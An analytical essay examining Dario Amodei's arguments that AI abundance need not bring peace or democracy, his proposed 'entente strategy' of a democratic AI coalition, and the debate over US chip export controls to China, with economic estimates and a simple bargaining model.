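# Dario Amodei's view of AI abundance and conflict in "Machines of Loving Grace"

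## Why Amodei thinks abundance does not bring peace by itself

In October 2024, Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI could do. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, he has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and was vice president of research at OpenAI until 2021, when he and his sister Daniela left to co-found Anthropic. Anthropic often discusses AI's dangers, and Amodei opens the essay by denying that this makes him a pessimist.

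In most of "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei forecasts abundance, meaning a large rise in health, income and available goods. In the chapter "Peace and governance", he argues that people could have all of this and still fight each other or live under dictators.

### Powerful AI and the compressed 21st century

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Once it exists, he expects biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". His guesses for that period include the end of most cancer, reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

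For each field, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps and what else limits progress. He thinks it helps enormously in biology, because much of the progress comes from a handful of discoveries, such as gene editing, that are often made by the same few people. He doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments still take time. He also lists "constraints from humans", such as laws, habits, corruption, and governments that will not change course. His confidence falls as these constraints become the main obstacle. He is surest about inventing cures, less sure about economic growth in poor countries, and least sure about politics.

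### Twenty percent a year

Amodei puts income per head at roughly $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is GDP growth of 20% a year. Half would come from better economic decisions, with AI doing the work of finance ministers and central bankers, and half from AI-accelerated technology spreading through markets, as mobile phones did in Africa. His precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew at about 10% a year in the late 20th century under human planners. He is imagining twice that rate in countries where he names corruption and weak institutions as obstacles. He calls this a goal that won't be reached by default, and he worries that automation could make things harder for countries that have yet to industrialise.

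Amodei says his scenario of 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 per head becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure was a little over $13,000 in 2024, so the region would nearly reach it in ten years but would have less than half of it after five.

But the 20% is growth in total GDP, and the region's population grows by about 2.5% a year. Income per head would therefore grow by about 17% a year (1.20/1.025 ≈ 1.17), reaching $9,700 after ten years and China's 2024 level after twelve. Amodei also says that much of the rest of the developing world would pass today's US income. Even with no population growth, a country would have to start at about $12,100 per head to do that in ten years, and most developing countries are well below that at market exchange rates.

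Getting from $2,000 to $9,700 in a decade would still be extraordinary, so these corrections don't weaken the humanitarian case much. They matter more for relations between countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei loosely restated the forecast as sustained growth of 10–20% a year, without tying it to poor countries. If US income per head grew at 10% a year over the same decade, it would reach about $194,500. The ratio between the two regions' incomes would fall from 37 to 20, but the gap would widen from $73,000 to about $185,000. Both would be much better off, but the rich country could still spend far more on weapons than the poor one.

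### The argument of "Peace and governance"

Amodei begins by assuming that disease, poverty and inequality have fallen sharply. Even then, he writes, "Humans are still a threat to each other." He accepts that technology and economic development tend to bring democracy and peace, but calls this "a very loose trend" with frequent backsliding. People at the start of the 20th century thought war was behind them, and two world wars followed. Around the end of the Cold War, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama wrote of a final triumph of liberal democracy, which has not happened. American policymakers expected trade to liberalise China as it grew richer, but China did not liberalise.

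Europe in 1914 was poor by later standards, so anyone who thinks real plenty would be different can dismiss that example. China is harder to dismiss, because incomes there rose many times over within a couple of generations and the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power.

Amodei also argues that conflict is adversarial. Both sides can use AI, and a gain for one may simply be a loss for the other. Extra intelligence helps so much in medicine because diseases don't use it to counter new treatments. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace and democracy in the way he expects it to favour health.

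Amodei argues that AI may favor autocracies over democracies, because autocrats want better propaganda and surveillance. His 2026 essay adds that present-day autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, since people sometimes refuse to do terrible things. An autocracy that runs on AI would no longer have that limit.

Amodei therefore concludes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and that people will have to fight for it. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies takes the lead in powerful AI and shares its benefits with countries that support the coalition.

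Amodei's argument has a gap because he treats peace and democracy as if they came together. Surveillance and propaganda explain why a rich country might stay a dictatorship, but not why it would attack anyone. A world of prosperous autocracies that leave each other alone is unattractive, but it is a kind of peace, and Amodei says little in the chapter about why it would break down. Max Tegmark, the physicist and AI safety campaigner, challenges this part of the argument when he claims that shared prosperity removes the motive to dominate.

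Amodei expects abundance to help democracy only if democracies control the most powerful AI, and even then he expects a long struggle. He says mental health, well-being and education go with less support for authoritarian leaders, so improving them should weaken that support. People also tend to want more say in how they are governed once their other needs are met. Democracies could supply information and AI services that autocracies lack the skill to block. Repressive governments survive partly by hiding from citizens how many others are also fed up, and Amodei imagines every dissident carrying an AI as good at organising as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

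On this view, the loose trend is too weak to bring democracy by itself but strong enough to help once democracies are ahead. Both can be true, but much of the argument then depends on how weak the trend is.

### What the data show about income, democracy and war

Rich countries are far more likely than poor ones to be democracies. This could be because growth turns dictatorships into democracies, or because democracies arise for many reasons but last only where people are well off. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tried to separate these explanations with data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They found that development did not affect a dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy, but it did affect whether a democracy survived. No democracy in their data fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, at about $6,055 per head in 1985 dollars. If they are right,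 AI-driven growth would do more to protect Ghana's democracy than to create one in China.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, doubted that income does even this much. Some old feature of a country's history may have made it both rich and democratic, without either causing the other. The United States, for example, is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little. So the economists used country fixed effects to compare each country with itself over time, testing, for instance, whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer. The link between income and democracy then disappeared. They also tried instrumental variables, which use only changes in income that plausibly have nothing to do with a country's own politics, and again found no causal effect. Over 500 years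 income and democracy did rise together, which they attribute to countries having set out on different paths long ago. Their follow-up, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, found that higher income does not prevent democracies from collapsing either, which contradicts the one encouraging result in Przeworski and Limongi.

Later research has partly restored the link between income and democracy. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, Cervellati, Jung and colleagues reran the Acemoglu estimates and let the effect of income differ between groups of countries. In the version they published in 2014, higher income favoured democracy in countries that had never been colonies and worked against it in former colonies, so the average effect was near zero. This is awkward for Amodei because nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa was colonised.

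Treisman (2020), a political scientist who reviewed the whole debate, finds that the link between income and democratisation strengthens for a while when many autocratic leaders lose office in the same period. Two such periods coincide with the first two waves of democracy. Treisman (2015) had found that higher income tends to produce a democratic breakthrough only after the dictator leaves, and that fast growth helps the dictator stay in power in the short run. Amodei forecasts very fast growth and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. Treisman's findings suggest that both could keep autocrats in power for longer.

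Carles Boix's *Democracy, Development and the International System* (2011) offers the best support for Amodei's conditional optimism. It argues that development promotes transitions to democracy and stabilises existing democracies, but that this effect depends on the international order, particularly on whether the great powers back democrats or dictators in smaller countries. Amodei similarly claims that prosperity will favour democracy if democracies are the dominant powers.

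In "Make Trade Not War?" (2008), the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied military conflicts between countries from 1950 to 2000. Pairs of countries that traded heavily with each other were less likely to fight, because they would lose that trade in a war. But countries that were more open to trade with the rest of the world were more likely to fight, because they could replace any single partner. The study is about trade, not AI, but by the same logic, a country that can use AI to make what it used to buy from a neighbour has less to lose by quarrelling with that neighbour.

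"Very loose" therefore seems fair, though the connection is perhaps even looser in the poorest countries. All of this evidence also comes from economies that needed most of their people to work. Amodei's second essay is about what happens when economies no longer need that.

### Abundance as a danger to democracy

In the last section of "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei acknowledged that AI may eventually become so cheap and broadly capable that most people can contribute nothing the economy needs. He treated this mainly as a question of how people would live and find meaning, and mentioned a universal basic income as part of an answer.

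*The Adolescence of Technology* treats abundance as a political problem. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population to run. If AI does the work, ordinary people lose that leverage and "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". A small, enormously wealthy group could then steer government policy without a coup, because everyone else could no longer exert pressure by withholding their labor.

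Amodei gives this only a paragraph, saying that others have written about it, but it could use more. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are probably the closest existing case, since their governments live on revenue that few citizens are needed to produce, and they are rich without being democratic. By contrast, pensioners in rich democracies do no paid work, yet politicians still seek their support. But those states depend on taxes from people who work, and it is hard to know how much politicians would still seek pensioners' support if that were no longer true.

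Amodei compares Elon Musk's fortune with John D. Rockefeller's, which came to about 2% of US GDP in Rockefeller's day. The same share now would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion in January 2026, before most of AI's economic effect had arrived. He concedes that the ratio is only a benchmark, because a fortune is a stock and GDP is a yearly flow. He then imagines AI and chip companies with revenue of about $3 trillion a year, or 5% of the $60 trillion at which he values all labour each year. A company could earn that much by supplying a quarter of all labour at a fifth of the human price. Companies with that revenue might be worth $30 trillion, and personal fortunes would run well into the trillions.

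Anthropic's own economists have since modelled a milder version of this. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios, not predictions, for the US economy to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, GDP is 32% larger, unemployment is nearly 12%, and labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Workers as a group would then gain nothing from the growth, because their income would equal 59% of the original GDP (45% of 1.32), against 60% before. Income from capital would rise by about 80%.

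By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was warning of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where growth is easy but hard to share. He also feared that AI companies might capture the state, as the East India Company and the industrialists of America's Gilded Age had at times grown strong enough to do. His remedies are mostly economic: wage insurance, incentives for companies to keep staff, and, if the loss of work proves permanent, long-term income support funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. These measures would keep people fed, but would not restore the leverage they had when their work was needed. In the January essay he had also warned that job losses and concentrated wealth could bring public anger and civil unrest, just when governments have to deal with AI's other dangers.

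## The entente strategy and its use of abundance as an inducement

In the "Peace and governance" section, Amodei separates conflict between countries from the struggle between democracy and autocracy within each country. He proposes the entente strategy for the first problem and calls it his "current guess". An entente is an understanding between states that falls short of an alliance, like the one between Britain, France and Russia before 1914. In a footnote, he credits the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation, which he says "lays out roughly the strategy I describe".

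Two months after the essay, others in Washington made a similar proposal. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Amodei later thanked two of its four authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on his June 2026 essay.

### The steps

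The coalition first has to gain a clear advantage in AI, though Amodei says even a temporary one would count. To do this, it secures its own supply of chips, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. How well chip controls limit that access is disputed.

The coalition then uses its lead in AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. At the same time it offers AI's benefits, the carrot, to more and more countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually, he hopes, these adversaries will be better off taking the same bargain as everyone else, in which they would stop competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits, and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

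If the strategy works, the result could be what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the United States without a military equal, but the advantage didn't last. Amodei thinks democracies may be able to turn a temporary AI lead into a more durable advantage, though he doesn't explain how.

The entente strategy is how Amodei reconciles his optimism about AI with his fear of autocracy. He thinks abundance tends to favour democracy, but not reliably. He also expects AI's benefits to be so valuable that governments will change their behaviour to get them. For this inducement to work, the coalition must be able to withhold the benefits, and rivals must be unable to seize them or quickly build their own. The coalition therefore also needs superior force.

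The strategy requires the coalition to withhold some benefits, which is hard to reconcile with an earlier section of the essay, where Amodei writes that leaving the developing world behind would be "a terrible moral failure". He hopes that perhaps half of AI's health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Giving medicines to everyone would leave the coalition with less to bargain with, but withholding them would mean that people die of curable diseases because of their governments' foreign policy. He never says which benefits would be conditional.

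### Atoms for Peace

Amodei says the offer would be "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and other fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. Congress loosened American secrecy rules the next year, and the United States then supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. Recipients promised not to use this help for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of his proposal, began work in 1957 and now inspects nuclear facilities.

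Scholars still disagree about whether Atoms for Peace helped to spread nuclear weapons. Reactors and trained physicists are also useful to a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that people overstate the danger, because a civilian programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and lets foreign suppliers threaten to withdraw their help. Civilian help also became part of the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which nearly every country has joined.

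A coalition could keep much more control over AI than the United States kept over reactors. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the US could use AI's benefits in diplomacy, lists several ways to do this. The US could share narrow models built for medicine, or general models one to three generations behind its best. It could also offer monitored access over the internet while keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) to itself. A country that misused an online model could lose access the same day, whereas India kept its reactor after its 1974 nuclear test.

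The comparison is weaker when it comes to what each offer requires in return. Eisenhower asked for a promise of peaceful use and didn't require countries to become democratic, so the shah's Iran and Franco's Spain both received American reactors. Amodei asks countries to support the promotion of democracy, which is a harder condition for a dictator to accept.

### An illustration of the bargain

The following model is invented, and only illustrates how the parts of the offer interact. Suppose a rival values the shared benefits at B and the autonomy it would lose by joining at A. If it stays out, it has a probability p of overtaking the coalition, an outcome it values at W. It joins if B − A is greater than pW.

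With B = 50, A = 20 and W = 100, joining is worth 30, so the rival joins if p, its chance of overtaking the coalition, is below 0.30. But if joining threatens the rulers' hold on power and A rises to 45, joining is worth only 5. The rival then joins only if p is below 0.05, so the coalition would need a large enough lead to keep p that low.

The stick can also help by making failure worse for the rival. If staying out and losing would leave the rival 20 worse off, its threshold rises from 0.05 to about 0.21.

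More abundance strengthens the inducement only up to a point. If AI becomes ten times as valuable, the coalition has ten times as much to offer, but overtaking it is also worth ten times as much. With B = 500, W = 1,000 and A still at 20, the threshold rises only from 0.30 to 0.48. However large the benefits become, the threshold can't pass 0.50 unless the coalition shares a larger fraction of them.

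The loss of autonomy is the most awkward term for Amodei because his plan to give dissidents AI that autocrats cannot block increases it. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* identifies the new part of his proposal as the combination of that plan with the inducement, in which autocracies are offered AI's benefits to stop competing and the same technology then defeats their censorship. The essay is public, so autocrats can see this too. They decide whether to accept the offer, and they would bear the risk, while the cures and growth would go mostly to their citizens.

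The coalition could make its offer easier to accept by promising to leave those rulers alone. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists, among other possible benefits, diplomatic assurances about the treatment of particular people, such as party leaders, and guarantees not to carry out certain kinds of surveillance. Such promises might well secure peace with a rival, but the coalition would have to give up, at least for a time, on democracy in that country, which Amodei also wants.

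### The June 2026 version

"Policy on the AI Exponential" sets out the plan again in more detail and makes a stronger case for its military side. Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and 10 million on weapons research. He writes that a war between a nation with powerful AI and one three years behind might be like Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

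Members of Amodei's coalition would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI and against adversaries' AI by jointly producing enough cyberdefences and drones, sharing intelligence, and reserving some computing power for classified work. They would spread AI's economic benefits faster among themselves, for instance by aligning their rules for approving medicines. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against their own people.

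The conditions for joining have changed most since 2024, when Amodei's plan required countries to support a strategy to promote democracy. By 2026, he wants the coalition to start with democracies and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but ready to meet its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He still wants to ensure that the most powerful nations are democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven ...". The plan now also covers dangers from AI itself, such as biological weapons and systems that act outside human control, and economic crises caused by job losses. He has dropped the comparison with Atoms for Peace and the phrase "eternal 1991".

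In terms of the illustration, Amodei has lowered A. A monarchy that doesn't depend much on AI surveillance could join without holding elections. China's rulers might still lose a great deal by joining, since they would have to give up tools they use to stay in power. That demand is hard to reconcile with "full authority" over a country's own affairs.

The United States doesn't fully meet Amodei's own standards either. He says current law allows the government to buy Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis, which one of his safeguards would stop. He doesn't say who would judge whether a member meets the standards.

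### What exists by December 2026

Governments have built pieces of this coalition, but separately and with different members.

Pax Silica, a grouping the Trump administration set up to protect the AI supply chain, most closely resembles the part of the entente strategy about chips. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) says it includes 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the US, and note that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, though Bean defends it. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with prosperity, technological progress and economic security. In November 2026 the US and nine other participants also signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026)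 lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both hereditary monarchies, among the signatories.

The American aims also differ from Amodei's. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who promotes Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the US must make American-led systems "the global default". Amodei's June essay criticises this habit of treating AI as trade policy. To outsiders, the group already looks like an attempt at isolation. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it "an exclusive small circle" blockading the AI supply chain.

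The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which covers a different part of the plan, came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on November 9, 2026. Anthropic signed it, and Amodei joined the discussions by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary also took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

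The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for testing advanced models and to share information about serious incidents. Companies promised that they would be able to shut down models they control. The agreement sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks effective enforcement. It fits Amodei's call for coordination on AI's dangers, but it doesn't cover sharing chips, mutual defence or AI-powered repression, and it reserves no benefits for members. The signatories also want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", whereas the entente strategy depends on limiting some countries' access.

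### When the offer is credible

Countries will give something up for AI's benefits only if they expect to receive them. If the rival in the illustration thinks it has only an even chance of getting what the coalition promised, the benefits are worth 25 to it instead of 50. When A is 20, the rival joins only if its chance of overtaking is below 0.05, the same threshold as when joining threatened its rulers. When A is 45, it stays out even if it has no chance of overtaking, unless the coalition can also threaten it.

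*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways to make such promises believable. The US could build a record of keeping smaller promises first, accept international inspection, sign formal treaties, or place valuable resources in escrow and lose them if it broke the deal. The two sides could also move in small, reversible steps. China, for example, might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the US cheated.

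All of these depend on the stronger side having something to lose by cheating. A country with sufficiently advanced AI might be rich enough to ignore sanctions and strong enough to ignore threats. It could then break almost any agreement with few consequences. If other countries merely suspect that the US will reach that position, they may refuse deals that would otherwise suit them. This is a serious problem for the entente, because the coalition is trying to reach something like that position. As its lead grows, a rival has less chance of winning, which should make the offer more attractive, but also less reason to believe that the benefits will keep coming.

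One way out is to share power as well as benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* uses "power-sharing" for help that changes the balance of power between giver and receiver, such as giving the receiver a say in how the most advanced models are used. It suggests that ordinary benefits might not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, and that China might attack US data centres pre-emptively if it feared a decisive American lead. Amodei's 2026 plan offers members something like power-sharing, since a country with its own chips and chipmaking equipment is much harder to cut off than one using an American model over the internet. That makes the offer more believable to allies. Rivals would get the chips and equipment only after joining, and every chip they received would narrow the lead that was supposed to persuade them.

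A coalition that asked less of countries might find it easier to make a credible promise. In "Chips for Peace", a proposal discussed in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Cullen O'Keefe suggests that members regulate AI at home and help stop the spread of dangerous capabilities. Shared benefits would compensate them for doing so. Countries would give up much less than their chance of leading in AI, so the promised benefits wouldn't have to be nearly as large or as certain.

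The early signs on keeping smaller promises are poor. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued a directive preventing foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, as SecurityWeek reported from that month's G7 summit. The directive covered citizens of allied democracies, the first countries Amodei wants in the coalition, so Anthropic could not have kept a promise to give them access even if it had made one.

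## Anthropic's case for chip export controls since 2025

Amodei's coalition needs a lead over China to have much bargaining power, and he thinks the surest way to gain that lead is to stop selling China advanced AI chips. The United States first restricted these sales in October 2022. In January 2025 Amodei called for tighter rules in a Wall Street Journal article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. Within three weeks, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have shown that chips mattered less than Amodei and Pottinger thought.

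### DeepSeek and the two worlds

The company, DeepSeek, had released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones on some tasks. It said training V3 cost about $6 million. Many people concluded that good AI no longer needed many chips, and shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, fell about 17%.

Amodei replied the same month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 roughly matched American models 7 to 10 months older, and he thought it was about a factor of two behind the best of them, so a model costing an eighth as much as its American predecessors would have been "on trend". The $6 million also covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the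 major American companies had only two to three times as many.

He also argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings training better models. If each chip produces more intelligence, governments have more reason to care who owns it.

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He was certain American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar, and he doubted it would stay balanced, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a huge industrial base. If China didn't, only the US and its allies would have powerful AI, and the world would be unipolar, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought "a temporary lead could be parlayed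 into a durable advantage". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that there are other choices besides an American or a Chinese AI dystopia.

Amodei has since been more modest about how long the lead could last. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible". In "The Adolescence of Technology", he called chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He compared selling them to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. But he conceded in a footnote that controls can delay autocracies by only a few years, since China will eventually build its own chips.

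A lead of a few years lasts only if something irreversible happens during it. AI might improve itself too quickly for the country behind to catch up, or the leading country might use the time to set the terms on which everyone lives with AI. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei hoped for the second outcome, with the US negotiating an international regime "from a place of strength". He also wants the lead so that American companies can be more careful.

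### Withholding chips while sharing the benefits

In a footnote to the DeepSeek essay, Amodei says the goal is to prevent military dominance, not to deny China AI's benefits in science, medicine and quality of life. "Everyone should be able to benefit from AI", he writes. Three months earlier, he had proposed using those benefits to reward countries that joined the coalition. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him for ChinaTalk, asked how export controls fitted with his hopes for human flourishing when a sixth of humanity lives in China.

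Amodei answered that they were parts of "a single worldview". An American company, he said, could keep the model on its own servers and let Chinese customers use it over the internet. It could rent them large amounts of the model's time to find a cancer drug or produce energy more efficiently, while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or how to find nuclear submarines. He said that in the long run everyone should have access to all uses of AI.

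This works best for medicine. A drug that AI discovers in Boston can treat a patient in Shanghai, and China doesn't need advanced chips to buy it. Economic growth is harder to separate from chips, because it would come from running AI continuously throughout the economy. If Americans own the chips, they can switch off much of China's economy. Amodei values this control. He told ChinaTalk that he worried less about Chinese companies renting chips in Western data centres, because the owner can "yank the access" at once, though he also wanted large-scale renting stopped before powerful AI arrives. Beijing would presumably see that control as a reason to refuse remote access. Growth also pays for armies, so even purely civilian services would add to the industrial strength that worried him about a bipolar world.

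Anthropic hasn't opened the channel its chief executive described. It doesn't offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies based in China or other unsupported countries. A drug company in Singapore that is majority-owned by a Chinese company, for example, can't use Claude to look for a cancer treatment. Anthropic said it imposed the ban because Chinese law can force such companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

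In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, then training their own models on its answers. This method, called distillation, lets a customer who can ask a model enough questions copy some of its abilities. It is a serious problem for the plan to share benefits over the internet, because blocking questions about bombs doesn't prevent distillation.

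The US can withhold chips from China and still share the medicines that AI helps develop, but it can't also give China AI-driven economic growth on terms that China controls. The footnote and the entente strategy are compatible if everyone gets the cures and only the means to run AI at scale are conditional. Amodei has never said that he would divide the benefits this way, or specified any other division clearly enough for a rival to know what it was being offered.

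### Nvidia's case against the controls

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50% in four years, and he said the restrictions had given Chinese chipmakers the spirit, energy and government support to develop faster. By October 2025, he said Nvidia's share was zero.

He argues that a Chinese AI company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that makes the Ascend line of AI chips. Huawei then has more money for research, and Chinese engineers, who make up a large part of the world's AI talent, start writing software for Ascend instead of Nvidia's chips. Once that software is good, Huawei can sell the chips and software together abroad. In his view, Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for its next chips, and the US loses the leverage of being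 able to cut off chips that China depends on.

This last point should trouble Amodei, since the entente also relies on rivals wanting something the coalition can take away.

Some independent researchers have been sceptical for other reasons. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie argue that hardware controls are futile because better software lets Chinese companies train good models on older or permitted chips. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that export controls had reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by about $130 billion, and they found little sign that those suppliers had gained new customers in friendlier countries.

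Amodei accepted part of Nvidia's argument when Schneider put it to him, saying that China will probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to be 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030, which made 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant". He also wanted to keep restricting chipmaking machines, so that gaining new customers wouldn't quickly help Huawei make better chips.

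By January 2026 Amodei was making a stronger claim. In another footnote to "The Adolescence of Technology", he says that refusing to sell chips would be right even if powerful AI were much further off. He argues that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the US does, so Americans can't get it "addicted" to their chips, and sales only help it in the meantime. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, which supports his view of China's determination. But the controls could still make China build that industry sooner. If powerful AI is 15 years away, and the controls bring a competitive Huawei forward by five, the US would enter the critical period with less of an advantage than if it had kept selling. Amodei's first reply is better, though it depends on his being right about timing.

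### What the controls have achieved

The gap in computing power between the US and China has probably grown, as Amodei predicted. In January 2025, he put DeepSeek's whole stock of chips at a third to a half of the first Colossus data centre. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison is rough because the earlier estimate covers all of a company's chips and the later one covers a single data centre.

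China's own production of AI chips remains small. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Each has around 80% of the raw speed of an H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023, so that output would equal about 480,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, all of them TPUs, which it makes with Google.

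The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, and never by more than 14. That average is close to the 7 to 10 months Amodei estimated for DeepSeek-V3, so a growing chip shortage had not visibly pushed Chinese developers further behind. They might have caught up altogether without the controls, but this can't be tested.

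Better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance, which helps to explain why such a large shortage might cause such a short delay. Suppose a Chinese developer is limited to a fourteenth of its American rival's computing power, roughly the ratio between the two data centres. It can match the rival's present model once better methods have cut the computing power needed by a factor of 14. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the reduction at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a reduction of 16- to 60-fold a year for matching a level that someone else has already reached.

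| Yearly fall in computing needed | Estimate from | Time to make up a 14-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Amodei, January 2025 | 23 months |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 18 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 11 to 12 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 8 months |

The 60-fold figure may be too high. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used unusually large amounts of computing for the performance they achieved, so later developers could beat them with much less. Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad, so their shortage of computing is probably less than 14-fold. Still, even Amodei's own estimate of the rate of progress gives a delay of about two years, the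 most he thought possible.

Anthropic has published evidence that chips matter less for training than Amodei suggested. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in ability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That many operations would take about 33,000 H100s, not millions of chips, three months at 40% of their peak speed. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips, many of them weaker, could have done it in perhaps four months.

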